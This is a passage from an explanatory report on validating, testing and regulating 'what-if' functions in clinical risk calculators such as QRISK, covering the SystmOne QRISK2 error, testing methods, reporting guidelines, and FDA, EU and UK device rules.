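Restricting the analysis to people with a realistic chance of each option made the estimates more stable, but most were still in the wrong direction. The problem therefore seems to be confounding as well as a lack of suitable patients.

Sperrin and colleagues conclude that the exercise cannot show whether their model is well calibrated. That seems right, because a method that makes statins look harmful cannot be trusted to judge predictions about taking them. The result is not evidence that the model is wrong, and perfect calibration with the same weights would have been no more convincing. The model's treatment effects therefore still lack an independent test.

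Their check on known drug effects is also a useful precaution for other developers, who can test whether their weights reproduce a reliable trial result before using them to judge a model. A failure is a clear warning about the weights, though a match would not rule out confounding in other treatments.

### Checking that the software runs the right model

A sound model can give wrong answers if the software feeds it the wrong inputs. In May 2016, the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), announced an investigation into the QRISK2 calculator in SystmOne, a record system made by TPP. About a third of English general practices used SystmOne. Reports at the time attributed the fault to how the software translated codes in patients' records into QRISK2 inputs, and suggested that it might date back to 2009. Some patients may have received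 statins unnecessarily, and others may have missed out on them. The MHRA considered the risk to individual patients low, but practices had to review those affected.

This error was in the software around the QRISK2 formula, so the model's published validation could not have revealed it. Developers can look for such faults by running the same test patient records through the clinical software and a trusted copy of the model, then comparing the results. The records should include missing values, unusual units and old diagnostic codes.

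A what-if function needs extra tests because an edited record can trigger code that the original record does not. Suppose the software wrongly treats former smokers as people who have never smoked. A test that used only the invented smoker's original record would miss the error, because the current risk of 18% would be correct. The risk after quitting would appear as 10.4% instead of 12.4%.

Developers can also check some properties without knowing the correct risk. Undoing an edit should restore the original prediction. Two independent edits should give the same result in either order. Changing a patient's weight should update the BMI, and closing the what-if screen should leave the medical record unchanged.

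### Testing with users and in clinics

Usability tests show whether people can operate the tool and understand the result. For a what-if display, testers could ask participants to find the editing control, identify which risk belongs to the real patient, and explain what the risk shown after an edit means. The test could also include the planted faults suggested earlier.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended at least 15 participants from each user group for the final usability test of a medical device. If 10% of users would make a particular mistake, a group of 15 has a 79% chance of including at least one of them. If 5% would make it, the chance is only 54%. A test of 15 people that finds no dangerous misreading is therefore weak evidence that such misreadings are rare.

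The next step is often silent running, in which the software processes live records but clinicians do not see its output. This can reveal missing data, delays and poor calibration at the hospital without affecting care. It cannot show how people use a what-if function, because nobody is making edits. Developers can partly compensate by applying a fixed set of edits to the live records each day. They could then count how often the tool rejects an edit, or how often the predicted risk rises after an edit that should lower it.

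In an early clinical evaluation, a small number of clinicians use the tool with real patients under close supervision. Researchers can log each edit and record what the clinician tells the patient. These records would show whether clinicians use the what-if function to make corrections, explore the model or choose treatment, and whether they confuse these purposes.

A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether the function improves decisions or health. Both groups should see the patient's current risk and the same information about treatment, but only one should be able to edit inputs. Otherwise, researchers could not isolate the effect of editing, as happened in the RICO study.

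Researchers would usually randomise whole practices, because a doctor who learns to use the display with one patient may explain risk differently to the next. Randomising practices makes the trial larger. The earlier estimate of about 2,200 smokers per group, for a trial that measures quitting, assumed that researchers would randomise individuals. If each practice contributed 50 smokers, and 5% of the variation in quitting were between practices, the trial would need 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as many smokers, or about 7,600 per group.

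A trial could show that a what-if tool improves patients' health even if the numbers it displays are wrong. For example, a tool that exaggerated the benefit of quitting smoking might persuade more people to quit than an accurate one would. Developers would therefore still need to test the predictions separately.

### What the reporting guidelines cover

TRIPOD+AI (Collins et al., 2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or evaluate a clinical prediction model. Authors should report the model's intended purpose and users, the data, how they handled any treatments patients received, and the model's performance. They should also explain how to deal with poor or missing inputs, and whether users must interact with the input data. The checklist has no item on edited inputs. The item on user interaction comes closest to what-if analysis, but it concerns the use of the model in general.

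PROBAST+AI (Moons and colleagues, 2025) helps reviewers judge studies of prediction models. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis. None of the questions covers whether the model's predictions hold when a user edits an input. A study could therefore be rated at low risk of bias for predicting risk under usual care, even if the model would mislead anyone who used it to compare treatments.

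DECIDE-AI (Vasey and colleagues, 2022) is a reporting guideline for early clinical evaluations of AI decision support. Its 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones cover how clinicians used the system, whether they followed its intended use, what errors occurred and how the researchers studied human factors. A team that followed it carefully might discover that doctors were misreading what-if edits, but no item specifically requires checking for this.

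Developers could fill the gap by reporting, for every field that users can edit, what real change the edit represents, where its effect comes from, what range the data support, and which of the tests above they have run.

### United States

Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), published on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The guidance is not legally binding, but developers use it to judge whether FDA is likely to regulate their product.

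To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four criteria, which two FDA officials set out in a webinar (Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*):

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
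- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

One of FDA's examples, similar to the calculators in earlier sections, predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test for strain on the heart. FDA considers that it fails the third criterion because it gives a single specific output. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It would still regulate a version that predicted events in the next 24 hours, or one that used genetic variants without established relevance.

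Whether software counts as a device also depends on the type of input. In Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the guidance, a single blood pressure result is an example of medical information, while a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Software that analyses such a pattern remains a device.

Neither the four criteria nor the cardiovascular example mentions hypothetical inputs, so it is unclear, for instance, whether a blood pressure the patient has never had counts as "medical information about a patient". A cautious developer would assume that the fourth criterion applies to predictions from edited inputs. FDA recommends that developers describe the algorithm, its data and its validation in plain language, and tell users the relevant "knowns/unknowns". For a what-if tool, it would make sense to include whether anyone has tested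 the edits.

The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that FDA has also withdrawn its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device. The withdrawal removes a source of advice on evidence, but software that meets the definition of a device must still follow the device rules.

### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Its definition of a device includes software that the manufacturer intends for the prediction, prognosis, prevention or treatment of disease, so a cardiovascular risk calculator for use with individual patients will usually qualify. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. For class IIa and above, an independent organisation called a notified body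 must assess the manufacturer.

Transitional rules allow some older software to stay on the market until the end of 2028, unless the manufacturer significantly changes its design or intended purpose. Adding a what-if function might count as such a change.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. An AI system that is a medical device counts as high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment. These requirements were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, includes a delay to 2 August 2028. Either way, the requirements do not yet apply as of December 2026. A separate proposal from December 2025 would change how the EU classifies medical software and reduce the overlap between the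 AI Act and medical device law.

A risk calculator that uses a neural network is clearly an AI system under the Act, but one that uses a fixed regression formula, such as QRISK3, may not be. That uncertainty does not affect QRISK3's status as a medical device.

### United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates devices under the amended Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The MHRA usually treats decision-support software as a device if it applies automated reasoning, even a simple calculation, to a patient's data. Most such software has been in class I, the lowest, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The MHRA has planned to move more software into higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have also had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents.

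Until at least June 2030, Great Britain will accept devices that comply with the EU's current regulation. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but NHS England has clinical safety standards for health software. These require manufacturers and the organisations that install their products to keep a log of hazards and explain how they have controlled them. For a what-if tool, the log should include the hazard that a doctor edits an input and mistakes the resulting risk for the effect of a treatment.

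### Adding a what-if function to an existing tool

In all three jurisdictions, how the software is regulated depends largely on what the manufacturer says it is for. In the EU, this intended purpose is determined by promotional material as well as the label and instructions. A company that describes its tool as a calculator of current risk, but advertises sliders that "show the effect of treatment", has probably given it a new intended purpose. The company would then need clinical evidence for the treatment effects as well as for the baseline risk. EU law also forbids manufacturers from claiming that a device has functions it lacks, so the advertisement could be unlawful if the sliders only rerun an ordinary prediction model.

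An audit mode that uses invented patients and plays no part in patient care may fall outside medical device rules. The same sliders are harder to exempt when they are used in a consultation, even if the screen shows a disclaimer.

Goal seeking could change a tool's regulatory status in the United States. FDA's third criterion allows software to list treatment options, but not to return one drug at one dose, which counts as a specific treatment output. FDA would overlook such an output only if no other option were clinically appropriate and the software met the remaining criteria. RIAS, the Korean tool that proposed 4.59 mg of bisoprolol, would be hard to defend on those grounds.

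Letting patients use the tool also affects how it is regulated, because the US exclusion covers only software for health professionals. FDA says its other digital health policies continue to apply to device software for patients and caregivers. The exclusion's criteria do not specifically address a doctor and patient moving the sliders together.

FDA regulates software for urgent decisions more strictly. Faruq and Deoras list software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as a device because it supports time-critical decisions. Adding an editor to such a system would not remove it from FDA oversight, even if clinicians used the editor only to decide which laboratory test to order.

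FDA's four criteria, the EU's Rule 11 and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not distinguish corrected inputs from hypothetical ones, and they set no standard for how closely an edited patient record must resemble those of real patients. But both EU laws require manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Researchers have warned for years that people read the change in a prediction after an edit as a treatment effect, so a manufacturer could hardly argue that this mistake was unforeseeable.
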